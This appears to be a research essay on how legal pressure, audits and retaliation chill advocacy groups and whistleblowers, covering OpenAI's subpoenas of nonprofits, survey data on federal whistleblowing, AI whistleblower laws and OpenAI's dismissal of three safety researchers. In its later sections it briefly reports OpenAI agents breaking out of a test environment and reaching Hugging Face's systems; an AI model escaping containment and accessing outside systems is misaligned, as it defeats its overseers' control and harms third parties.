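Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. He wrote that Encode had joined the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. An OpenAI lawyer made the same argument about the other critics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon said lawyers customarily ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request. He also said the law firm had called Calvin ahead to arrange delivery, and that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

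Some of this is reasonable, since OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Musk and could ask whether he was paying its critics. But Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later joined the campaign against its restructuring, pointed out that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō, which had all campaigned against the restructuring, had filed no brief in Musk's case. The evidence of a link to Musk was also sometimes very thin. OpenAI suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

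The demand for everything about SB 53 is the hardest to defend, because it covered documents with no connection to Musk. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had urged the governor to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements. A list of the people Encode was talking to about the bill would have been useful to OpenAI's lobbyists, whatever its lawyers intended. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would matter in judging the company, but the demand would alarm a small charity equally either way.

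Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas despite what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career". Colleagues who saw the same risk may have said nothing.

No judge seems to have decided whether the nonprofits had to comply. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that in late August a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from gathering more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta had played in it. The judge had become wary after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. But that order dealt with the takeover bid, not the nonprofits. Encode filed an objection and handed over nothing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. In October Kwon wrote that the period for collecting evidence had closed.

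Encode might well have won if OpenAI had pressed the matter. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, the federal appeals court that covers California held in 2010 that anyone seeking a campaign's internal messages for a private lawsuit must show that the messages are highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere. But a group needs a lawyer to make that argument, and Encode had one only because a firm worked for free.

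### What the groups did next

Encode's initial silence could easily be mistaken for fear. Calvin said nothing in public about the SB 53 demand until the governor had signed the bill at the end of September. He said he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits. A count of Encode's public criticisms of OpenAI would therefore show two unusually quiet months and then a burst in October, when Calvin's account spread widely online. His explanation is plausible, but only Encode's staff could have supplied it.

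Encode then got more attention than ever, according to Qureshi (2026), who interviewed its founder, Sneha Revanur. It also continued to win legislation, and it lists New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law requiring outside audits of AI developers among its successes. Calvin still comments on OpenAI's lobbying. In 2026, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* quoted him saying he was pleasantly surprised that the company had endorsed the Illinois approach. But Qureshi also describes Revanur's harder choice about how strongly to resist a company she would have to negotiate with for years. A group in that position may keep campaigning but soften its tone. Calvin's 2026 comment may not be a sign of this, since he had also praised some of OpenAI's safety research while accusing the company of intimidation.

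The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released a new coding model, according to Fortune (2026). LASST went further, with its lawyer Tyler Whitmer serving as one of the counsel in a suit that four nonprofits brought in November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, according to the plaintiffs' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*. The plaintiffs want a court to stop conduct that they say endangers the public. LASST is not a plaintiff, so it has contributed staff time without taking on a plaintiff's obligations.

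The San Francisco Foundation belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations formed to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's charitable assets. In January 2026 the coalition was planning more advocacy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). One member, PICO California, had accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation. Its director said the grant put no special limits on advocacy and PICO would stay in the coalition. A grant can make a critic more cautious without any threat, so a study of these groups should record the OpenAI grants they receive as well as the subpoenas.

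These seven groups were not silenced, but they are only the ones that had told the press about their subpoenas by October 2025. A group that quietly dropped its campaign after receiving a subpoena would have had little reason to tell the press. If three groups did this, 30 percent of recipients gave up, but an observer would see only the seven that didn't. The seven also had unusual help, including free lawyers and national press coverage.

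The Midas Project is the best evidence of resilience. It had one employee and hardly any money, yet it went on to publicly accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. But Johnston thought the tactic might have worked if he had been less experienced or more easily intimidated. Such people may have decided not to start a watchdog group.

For a fairer test, researchers could list the members of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition as of July 2025, before the first subpoenas, and follow what each did over the next year, whether or not OpenAI had targeted it. They would need to allow for the end of the original dispute in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring. That approval gave every member a reason to campaign less.

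### Suits that fail in court

The idea that a lawsuit can harm a group even if the group wins comes from the lawyer George Pring and the sociologist Penelope Canan, who coined the term SLAPP. They collected American civil complaints and counterclaims filed against private people or groups over what the targets had communicated to the government or voters about a matter of public concern. By the end of the 1980s they had studied 228 such suits, including claims against people who had spoken at zoning hearings or reported pollution.

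The targets won about three-quarters of the time. But the suits demanded millions of dollars on average and took about three years to resolve, which could be longer than the dispute that provoked them. Pring and Canan found that some people withdrew from public life after being sued, and that neighbours who heard about a case became wary too.

Their method is better for describing how such cases work than for estimating how often people fall silent. They found cases through activists, lawyers and court records, so the sample leaves out anyone who gave in after a threatening letter. It probably also overrepresents targets who fought, so the true proportion who defeat such threats could be much lower than three-quarters.

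The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe, a network of press freedom and civil society groups, has been counting European cases. Its first report, in 2022, identified 570 suits filed since 2010, most of them against journalists and media outlets. By its 2024 report the total was 1,049. The number of new suits hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, going from 161 to 166. The other 150 or so added to the total were mostly older suits that the coalition found later, as more people learned to report them.

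Such counts also measure attacks, which can become less frequent because they succeed in silencing people. If newspapers in a country stop writing about a litigious businessman, he has no articles to sue over. Measuring the chilling effect would require comparing press coverage of people who sue often with coverage of people who do not.

### Audits in Canada and election rules in Britain

Governments can use regulators to impose similar burdens on charities. In January 2012 Canada's natural resources minister, Joe Oliver, accused "environmental and other radical groups" of using foreign money to block development. That spring's budget gave the Canada Revenue Agency C$8 million to scrutinize charities' political activities more closely, and the agency planned about 60 audits. Charities could lawfully spend up to roughly 10 percent of their resources on non-partisan political work, but it was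 often unclear what counted as political.

Gareth Kirkby interviewed leaders of 16 charities for a 2014 master's thesis at Royal Roads University, promising them anonymity. They described an "advocacy chill", in which some charities toned down what they said and others lost time to paperwork. The interviews show how pressure changes a charity's decisions, but we can't infer how common this was among Canada's roughly 86,000 charities from 16 people who were willing to talk. The audits would reach fewer than one charity in a thousand, so any widespread caution must have come mainly from hearing about them.

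Charities had to declare their political activities on their annual returns, so in principle researchers could have looked for that caution there. But a nervous charity could declare less by calling the same work "public education", much as Kempner's scientists removed words from their grant applications, and a careful one might declare more than before because full records are useful in an audit. In 2018, after a court struck down the limit, Parliament allowed charities to do unlimited non-partisan policy work. The agency then dropped the questions about political activity from the return, so researchers cannot use them to check whether charities became bolder.

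Similar accusations have reached the US debate about AI. In July 2026, Rep. Gooden's office (2026) published a letter to the Justice Department about foreign influence, citing news reports of an investigation into an "anti-AI" network. A letter from one congressman is far less threatening than an audit programme, but Canada's audit programme followed a very similar complaint.

Britain's Lobbying Act of 2014 tightened the rules on campaign spending by groups that are not political parties. These groups had to register with the Electoral Commission if, in the year before a general election, they spent more than £20,000 in England, or £10,000 elsewhere in the United Kingdom, on activity that could "reasonably be regarded" as intended to influence voters. A charity campaigning on food banks might be unsure whether the rules applied to it, even if it had no interest in who won. When the government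 called an unexpected election in 2017, the rules applied to work that charities had done months before the election was announced.

In 2018 the Sheila McKechnie Foundation, which trains campaigners, published *The Chilling Reality*, based partly on a survey with 93 respondents. About half said the Act had affected their organisation's ability to pursue its mission. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, but this sample wasn't random. People who found the law burdensome had more reason to answer, and the foundation wanted the law changed. The survey is good evidence that dozens of charities felt constrained, but weak evidence about the other 160,000 in England and Wales.

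The Electoral Commission's public register is more objective, but a frightened charity can stay off it by keeping its spending below the threshold. Greenpeace was missing because it refused to register its campaigning before the 2015 election, and the commission fined it £30,000 in 2017. A simple count of registered groups would not distinguish charities that limited their spending out of caution from one that openly refused to register.

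### How a group can win and still say less

A legal demand first takes up staff time. If one person spends a month collecting documents, a three-person group loses about 3 percent of its working year, and a group with one employee loses 8 percent. The loss can matter far more if it comes at a critical time. OpenAI's subpoenas arrived during the last weeks of debate on SB 53 and shortly before the attorneys general decided on the restructuring. Johnston suspected that the company wanted to bury his group in paperwork at that moment. Lost time may lead to fewer reports, briefs and appearances at hearings, but these also decline when a campaign ends.

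Legal fees are easier to count. Calvin estimated that free representation saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $20,000 bill would have taken more than a quarter of The Midas Project's annual income. Larger American nonprofits list legal fees separately in their public tax returns, but small ones can file a shorter form that combines them with other professional fees. Free legal work may not appear as spending. The returns are therefore least informative about the groups that would have the most trouble affording a lawyer.

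A single legal demand can raise a group's costs for years by making it hard to insure. After the subpoena, Johnston tried to buy cover for legal costs, and every insurer refused, at least one of them because of OpenAI's dispute with Musk. In Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston describes making a group uninsurable as another way to constrain its speech. For example, suppose a report is worth $5,000 to a group after the effort of writing it, and defending a lawsuit would cost $200,000. If insurance covers all but the first $10,000, publishing is worthwhile as long as the chance of a suit is below 50 percent. Without insurance, the chance must be below 2.5 percent. Refusal letters are good evidence that groups are being denied insurance, but only the applicants and insurers have them.

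**Donors** may leave without saying so. OpenAI's demand for their names could worry them, as New Jersey's demand worried donors in the First Choice case. A group's total income appears in its tax return, usually a year or more later, and can hide the loss because publicity about a subpoena may attract new supporters while older ones withdraw. To detect the loss, groups would have to compare what their existing donors gave before and after the demand, which they could do without publishing any names.

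The loss of sources is the hardest to detect and perhaps the most serious for safety-relevant speech. The Midas Project had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston kept most of the requested material from the company, but a former employee who read about the subpoena would still learn that OpenAI had asked for such conversations, and anyone who then decided not to call would leave no record. A watchdog could log how many insiders contact it each month and look for a drop after a subpoena, but the next subpoena could demand that log.

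## What makes employees report wrongdoing or stay silent?

Insiders rarely take a concern to a watchdog group or a journalist. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees, 0.6 percent of those who had seen wrongdoing had told the news media, and the same share had told an outside advocacy group, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). A third had told their immediate supervisor, and 35 percent had told nobody. The Board has asked federal employees about wrongdoing since 1980. Other researchers have started from well-known whistleblowers or from frauds instead, and the choice of starting point strongly affects the results.

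### Starting from the people who spoke

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 people at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and the website of the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports.

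Of these 30 people, 17 suffered retaliation and the sources leave it unclear whether another three did, so the share is between 57 and 67 percent. Employers or colleagues harassed at least 27 percent, and at least 20 percent unjustly lost their jobs. Four people received death threats. Fear of retaliation weighed on 13 people but not on five, and the evidence on the other 12 was unclear, so the share is between 43 and 83 percent. These ranges leave out sampling error, which is about 18 points either way for a share of 60 percent in a sample of 30.

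Everyone in the sample spoke up, so it cannot show how many people stay silent out of fear. Thirteen people reported despite being afraid. Fear would have made no difference to who spoke up if the same proportion of their silent colleagues were afraid, but a large difference if nearly all of them were. Beri and Baker looked for information about these colleagues but found too little to release as data.

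Choosing well-known cases also skews the sample. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, whereas 57 percent of federal employees who reported wrongdoing in 2010 said nobody had identified them as the source. People who stay unknown seldom get onto a list of notable whistleblowers, and neither do those whose managers fix the problem. Half of the 30 first reported to somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. That pattern may be common among people whose managers ignore them, but it is weak evidence of how often managers listen.

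Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales avoided some of these problems in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by starting from the frauds. They traced who had brought to light each of 216 cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had exposed 17 percent, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent). Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said their employer had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or sharply changed their duties. The study covered only frauds that somebody exposed, so it could not count the employees who knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

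### Thirty years of federal surveys

The Merit Systems Protection Board surveys a random sample of staff, which includes people who stayed silent. It asks whether they personally saw illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, whether they reported it, whether anyone identified them as the source, and what happened next. Response rates for the four surveys below were between 58 and 66 percent.

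| Survey | Saw wrongdoing | Of those, reported it | Of identified reporters, suffered or were threatened with reprisal | Of the silent, cited fear of reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 45% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 1983 | 25% | 31% | 23% | 37% |
| 1992 | 18% | 50% (60% by the 2010 definition) | 37% | 33% |
| 2010 | 11% | 65% | 36% | not asked in this form |

The first two rows cover the same 14 agencies and come from the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984). They show why a count of reports can mislead. Among 1,000 employees, about 450 would have seen wrongdoing in 1980 and 135 would have reported it, compared with 250 and 78 in 1983. Reports fell by more than 40 percent, but the share of witnesses who reported wrongdoing barely changed.

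Fear nevertheless seems to have grown. The share of silent employees who gave fear of reprisal as a reason rose from 20 to 37 percent, and the share of employees who reported but hid their identity rose from 24 to 41 percent of those who reported. Some frightened people may have reported anonymously instead of staying silent, which would keep the reporting rate steady. A survey that asks only whether people reported would miss this shift.

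The Board had also changed the question. In 1980 it showed people a list of ten kinds of wrongdoing and asked whether they had seen any. In 1983 it asked for a single yes or no before showing the list, and the form requested more personal details. A list helps people remember incidents, and extra personal questions can make nervous staff less willing to admit what they know. The Board doubted that these changes alone could explain a 20-point fall. But if the list had mainly reminded people of minor incidents, which staff seldom report, the reporting rate should have risen once the question came before the list. The rate hardly changed, so the new wording may have hidden a real fall in willingness to report.

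In the 1992 survey, described in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993), the reporting rate across the government was 50 percent, up from 30 percent. Congress had strengthened employees' protection with the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, and agencies had started programmes that encouraged staff to point out problems. But the share of identified reporters who experienced reprisals or threats also rose, from 24 to 37 percent. The new reporters may have raised more contentious matters, or staff may have become more willing to describe a poor appraisal as punishment.

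The definition of a report changed during the series to 2010. The 1993 publication left out people who had told only friends, relatives or coworkers, and the 2011 one included them. The two headline figures differ by 15 points, but the comparable rise was from 60 to 65 percent. Even that rise is doubtful as a sign of progress, because the share who told their immediate supervisor fell slightly, from 36 to 33 percent, and the share who told somebody not on the Board's list rose from 4 to 9 percent.

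The rate of reprisal stayed at about 36 percent despite the 1989 law and its 1994 amendments. Of the more than 40,000 people who answered the 2010 survey, only about 400 said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisal, and the Board put the margin of error for that group at about 5 points either way. The sample would also shrink at each step in a survey of an AI company. If 58 percent of 1,000 employees answered and the 2010 rates applied, 64 would have seen wrongdoing, 42 would have told someone, 18 would have been identified and about six would report reprisal, which is too few to track a trend.

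In later surveys the Merit Systems Protection Board asked all staff whether an official in their work unit had punished somebody for whistleblowing in the previous two years. *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports that 8.1 percent had seen or experienced this in 2010, 14.3 percent in 2016 and 6.5 percent in 2021. These figures and the 36 percent measure different things. A fall in the later figures is as ambiguous as a fall in lawsuits against critics, since there may be fewer whistleblowers to punish.

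The government cancelled a separate and larger annual staff survey for 2025. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, ran a substitute that November and December, which drew 11,000 respondents instead of the usual 500,000 or so, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026) reports that 22.5 percent were confident they could report a suspected violation of law without retaliation, compared with 71.9 percent in the official 2024 survey. The two samples are not directly comparable, so the 49-point gap is not an exact measure of the change, though sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The cancellation also shows a weakness of surveys run by employers, who can cancel them in the year when the answers matter most.

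### Futility, fear and doubt

Federal employees who stayed silent have cited futility more often than fear in every survey that covered their reasons. In 1980 and 1983, 53 percent said they thought nobody would correct the problem. In 1992, 59 percent said so, while 33 percent feared retaliation at work. Only 10 percent in 1992 thought that nothing *could* be done, so most doubted their managers' willingness to act.

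Respondents could choose several reasons, so the same person can appear in these figures as both afraid to report and doubtful that reporting would help. "Nothing would have been done" may also be easier to write on an official form than "I was afraid".

In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board asked all survey respondents what would affect their decision about whether to report it if they saw wrongdoing the next day. Seventy-four percent would worry about having enough proof, and 58 percent about whether the matter counted as fraud, waste or a danger. Fifty-four percent would doubt that anybody would act. Thirty-seven percent would fear suspension, demotion or dismissal. The Board concluded that personal consequences were not the most important factor.

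One figure behind that conclusion looks like a misprint. The Board's chart shows that 62 percent of employees thought protection from reprisal would be important in encouraging them to report, against 90 percent for a belief that somebody would correct the problem. The appendix breaks the 62 percent into 59.3 percent "very important" and 2.5 percent "somewhat important". The five answers to that question add up to only 76.9 percent, while the answers to the neighbouring questions add up to 100. If "2.5" should read "25.6", the 62 percent becomes 85 percent, and protection ranks fourth of the nine factors instead of seventh. More employees would still rate the belief that somebody would correct the problem as important, but the gap would be about 5 points instead of 28.

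Employees are much more likely to report serious wrongdoing. In 1992, 78 percent of federal employees who had seen someone tolerate a danger to public health or safety reported it, compared with 35 percent of those who had seen an official use a position for personal benefit. This gives some reason to hope that AI engineers will speak up about grave risks, although the 78 percent figure is based on only about 115 people. A blocked fire exit is also easier to prove than a prediction about what a future AI model might do, and federal employees worried most about proof.

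### How common is retaliation?

The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit that surveys employees across the economy, has reported far higher rates than the federal surveys. In its 2020 survey, 86 percent of American workers who had seen misconduct said they reported it, and 79 percent of those who reported it said they suffered retaliation. In 2017 the figures were 69 and 44 percent.

| Group | Share reporting retaliation |
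|---|---|
| Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds (Dyck, Morse and Zingales) | 82% |
| US workers who reported misconduct, 2020 (Ethics and Compliance Initiative) | 79% |
| Notable whistleblowers (Beri and Baker) | 57–67% |
| Identified federal reporters, 2010, including threats (Merit Systems Protection Board) | 36% |
| All federal employees, 2021, who saw or suffered it (Merit Systems Protection Board) | 6.5% |

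Much of the spread comes from who is in each group. A company has a stronger reason to punish someone who exposed a fraud that made the newspapers than a federal agency has to punish a clerk who reported wasted paper. Federal staff also have stronger job protection than most private employees. The wording of the survey question also affects the results. When the Board asked reporters who had been identified to tick what had happened to them in a 2010 survey, 22 percent ticked an actual reprisal and 13 percent a threat.

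The near doubling of retaliation among American workers in three years is harder to explain, even allowing for the pandemic. A change that large probably comes at least partly from the sample or from how people understood the question. Reporting also rose 17 points over the same period, which a simple theory of deterrence would not predict. Reporting and retaliation may rise together, as they did among federal employees between 1983 and 1992, if new reporters raise matters that others would have let pass.

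No figure in the table can be used as *p*, the chance of punishment in the decision rule, for an engineer at an AI company. Campaigners and journalists also have more reason to repeat the highest figures than the lower ones. An employee who hears that four in five whistleblowers suffer for reporting may stay silent in a workplace where the real risk is much lower.

### Making dismissal cheaper

Surveys can't separate the effect of fear from other differences between people who report and people who don't. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos isolated the financial cost of retaliation by studying unemployment insurance, the weekly payments that American states make to people who lose their jobs. Each state sets its own maximum payment, and states raise their maximums at different times. A higher maximum reduces the financial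 loss from losing a job without making the workplace safer or giving anyone a new legal right.

One study compared workplaces in states that had made unemployment benefits more generous with workplaces elsewhere, using employees' complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, as the measure of speech. Employees filed more complaints where benefits had risen.

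Under the decision rule, a small payment can change whether a worker complains. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $1,000 a week, would need 20 weeks to find another job, and puts the chance of dismissal after a complaint at 20 percent. With benefits of $400 a week, dismissal costs $12,000 and the expected cost of complaining is $2,400. If the state raises benefits to $500, dismissal costs $10,000 and the expected cost falls to $2,000. Workers who value the complaint at between $2,000 and $2,400, after allowing for the effort, now make it. The increase doesn't change what other workers do.

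This is better evidence of chilling than survey answers because it doesn't rely on people saying they were afraid. It also gives policymakers evidence of how speech responds to a particular remedy, which Kendrick thought courts usually lack. The comparison still assumes parallel trends, meaning that complaints would have changed similarly across states if none had raised benefits. That assumption could fail if a state raised benefits in a recession, when employers also cut corners on safety, or elected a government that both raised benefits and publicised workers' rights. Some of the additional complaints could also be weak, so their value depends on how often inspectors confirm them.

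Unemployment benefits would do little for AI engineers. California's maximum has long been $450 a week, or $11,700 over the usual 26 weeks. That is about 3 percent of a year's pay for someone who earns $400,000, and it doesn't replace unvested shares or protect a visa. An equivalent for AI staff would have to cover much larger losses, for instance through a fund that pays dismissed employees while they contest the dismissal. The experiment suggests that such a fund would lead to more reports, although nobody has tested it on people with this much to lose.

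### Paying people to report

A reward gives employees more to gain from reporting wrongdoing but doesn't reduce the risks. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the American government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. These suits are most useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but health care employees have no obvious reason to be much more conscientious than others, so the rewards may explain part of the gap.

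The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects because of their information. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage. They cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. The review found conflicting evidence on whether money crowds out moral motives. At least 87 percent of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to have such motives. In a 2010 survey, only 16 percent of federal employees said a cash award would matter to them. But survey answers can differ from behavior, and the health care cases are evidence of what people did.

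Rewards may do less to encourage reports about AI safety than reports of fraud. The chance of payment is small, since the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Rewards are also paid out of penalties, so a whistleblower would receive nothing if the company had broken no law. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation and offers no reward. Even if the state paid out 30 percent, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 per violation. By comparison, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement at nearly $2 million.

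### Protection for AI employees in late 2026

The most specific American law on AI whistleblowing is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier commissioned an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI developers more transparent. SB 53 bars companies that train the largest models from using contracts, policies or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting problems to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. This protection covers reports of a breach of SB 53 or of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single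 incident.

An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. That duty addresses the belief that reporting is futile, the reason federal employees gave most often for staying silent. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A recruiter or salesperson who learned of such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

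The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and may go straight to a regulator without first telling the company. They may go public if the regulator takes no suitable action within a set period, usually three months, or at once if the danger to the public is imminent. If a whistleblower suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. No contract can waive these rights. However, many employees of the leading developers work in the United States or Britain.

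**Federal law.** The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover AI employees throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would give people who suffered retaliation their jobs back, with back pay and compensation, according to the announcement on Capitol Releases. *S. 1792*, Legisletter's June 2026 copy of the bill's record, shows that it had not moved since it went to a Senate committee the day after its announcement. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups had urged the committee's chairman to back it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.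 In August 2026 all three were still proposals.

### Dangers that break no law

The Right to Warn signatories complained in 2024 that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, and this is still true for most American employees. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency might have had no protection under federal law, because it is unclear which rule the company would have been breaking. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect something much worse than a break-in.

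New safety laws narrow the gap between what is dangerous and what is illegal. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so skipping a promised test can now be a violation that an employee may safely report. The AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach even if no rule names it. The laws still don't cover dangers that neither the company nor the legislature has thought of, and the staff closest to a new model are likely to notice those first.

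Grassley's bill would fill the gap by also protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The law protecting federal whistleblowers has used nearly the same words since 1978, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not interpreted them to require a catastrophe. New York's general whistleblower law uses a similar standard, and British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger.

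Developers have reasons to prefer a narrower rule. Some warnings will be honest mistakes, and an employee expecting dismissal for poor work might file a vague one to gain legal protection. Requiring a reasonable belief partly guards against both. But the federal surveys suggest that a narrow rule has a large drawback. The doubts employees mentioned most often were whether they had enough proof and whether the problem was serious enough to count. Under a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, an engineer would have to settle both questions before speaking, about an event that has not happened. Many whose concerns meet the threshold will doubt that they do, and will stay silent for the reason Schauer gave in 1978.

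The breadth of the danger standard also matters less when the report is confidential. A regulator can check a mistaken warning and drop it, but a mistaken public warning can do the company lasting damage. This is a good argument for a broad standard for reports to government agencies and a stricter one for reports to the press, which is roughly the EU's approach.

A broad standard will bring in more weak tips, which staff will have to read. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips, which works out to 500 to 800 tips per person each year. If an AI office fell behind in the same way, employees would be left without an answer, and others with warnings would have good reason to think that nobody would act on them.

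## What is known about silence inside AI companies?

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Researchers studying chilling effects need a threat with a known date that a whole workforce heard about at once, and there had been few in the AI industry until then. Much of the dispute over the dismissals concerns the three employees' conversations with outside evaluators, which the new whistleblower laws do little to protect.

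### The three dismissals

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three members of its safety team and accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and that The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

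A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations.

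Each of them described a different reason for the dismissal.

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing materials and never shared intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

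OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the company's announcement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

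Later reports gave more detail about what OpenAI may have suspected. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert and reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

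A company that had just discovered a possible spy would have good reason to look closely at hidden messages. But people also use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and OpenAI had allowed Redwood's researchers to examine its internal records. To settle the dispute, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy that applied when the three researchers sent them. The messages may no longer exist, in which case the researchers can't prove their innocence and OpenAI is less able to prove its case.

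In their commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) note that Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea on 12 September, and that less than three weeks later OpenAI dismissed the employee who dealt with one of those evaluators. This looks inconsistent, though a company can promise evaluators access and still discipline someone who bypasses its procedure for granting it.

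### Whether or not OpenAI was right

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals should discourage staff from leaking designs, which is benign deterrence in Schauer's sense. They could still chill lawful speech, because colleagues do not know exactly what the three dismissed employees did. Suppose that calling an evaluator is worth $3,000 to an engineer, net of the effort, and that losing the job would cost $600,000. The engineer would call only if they thought the chance of dismissal was below 0.5 percent. An engineer who put it at 0.1 percent in September might reasonably put it at 1 percent in October, and so decide not to call.

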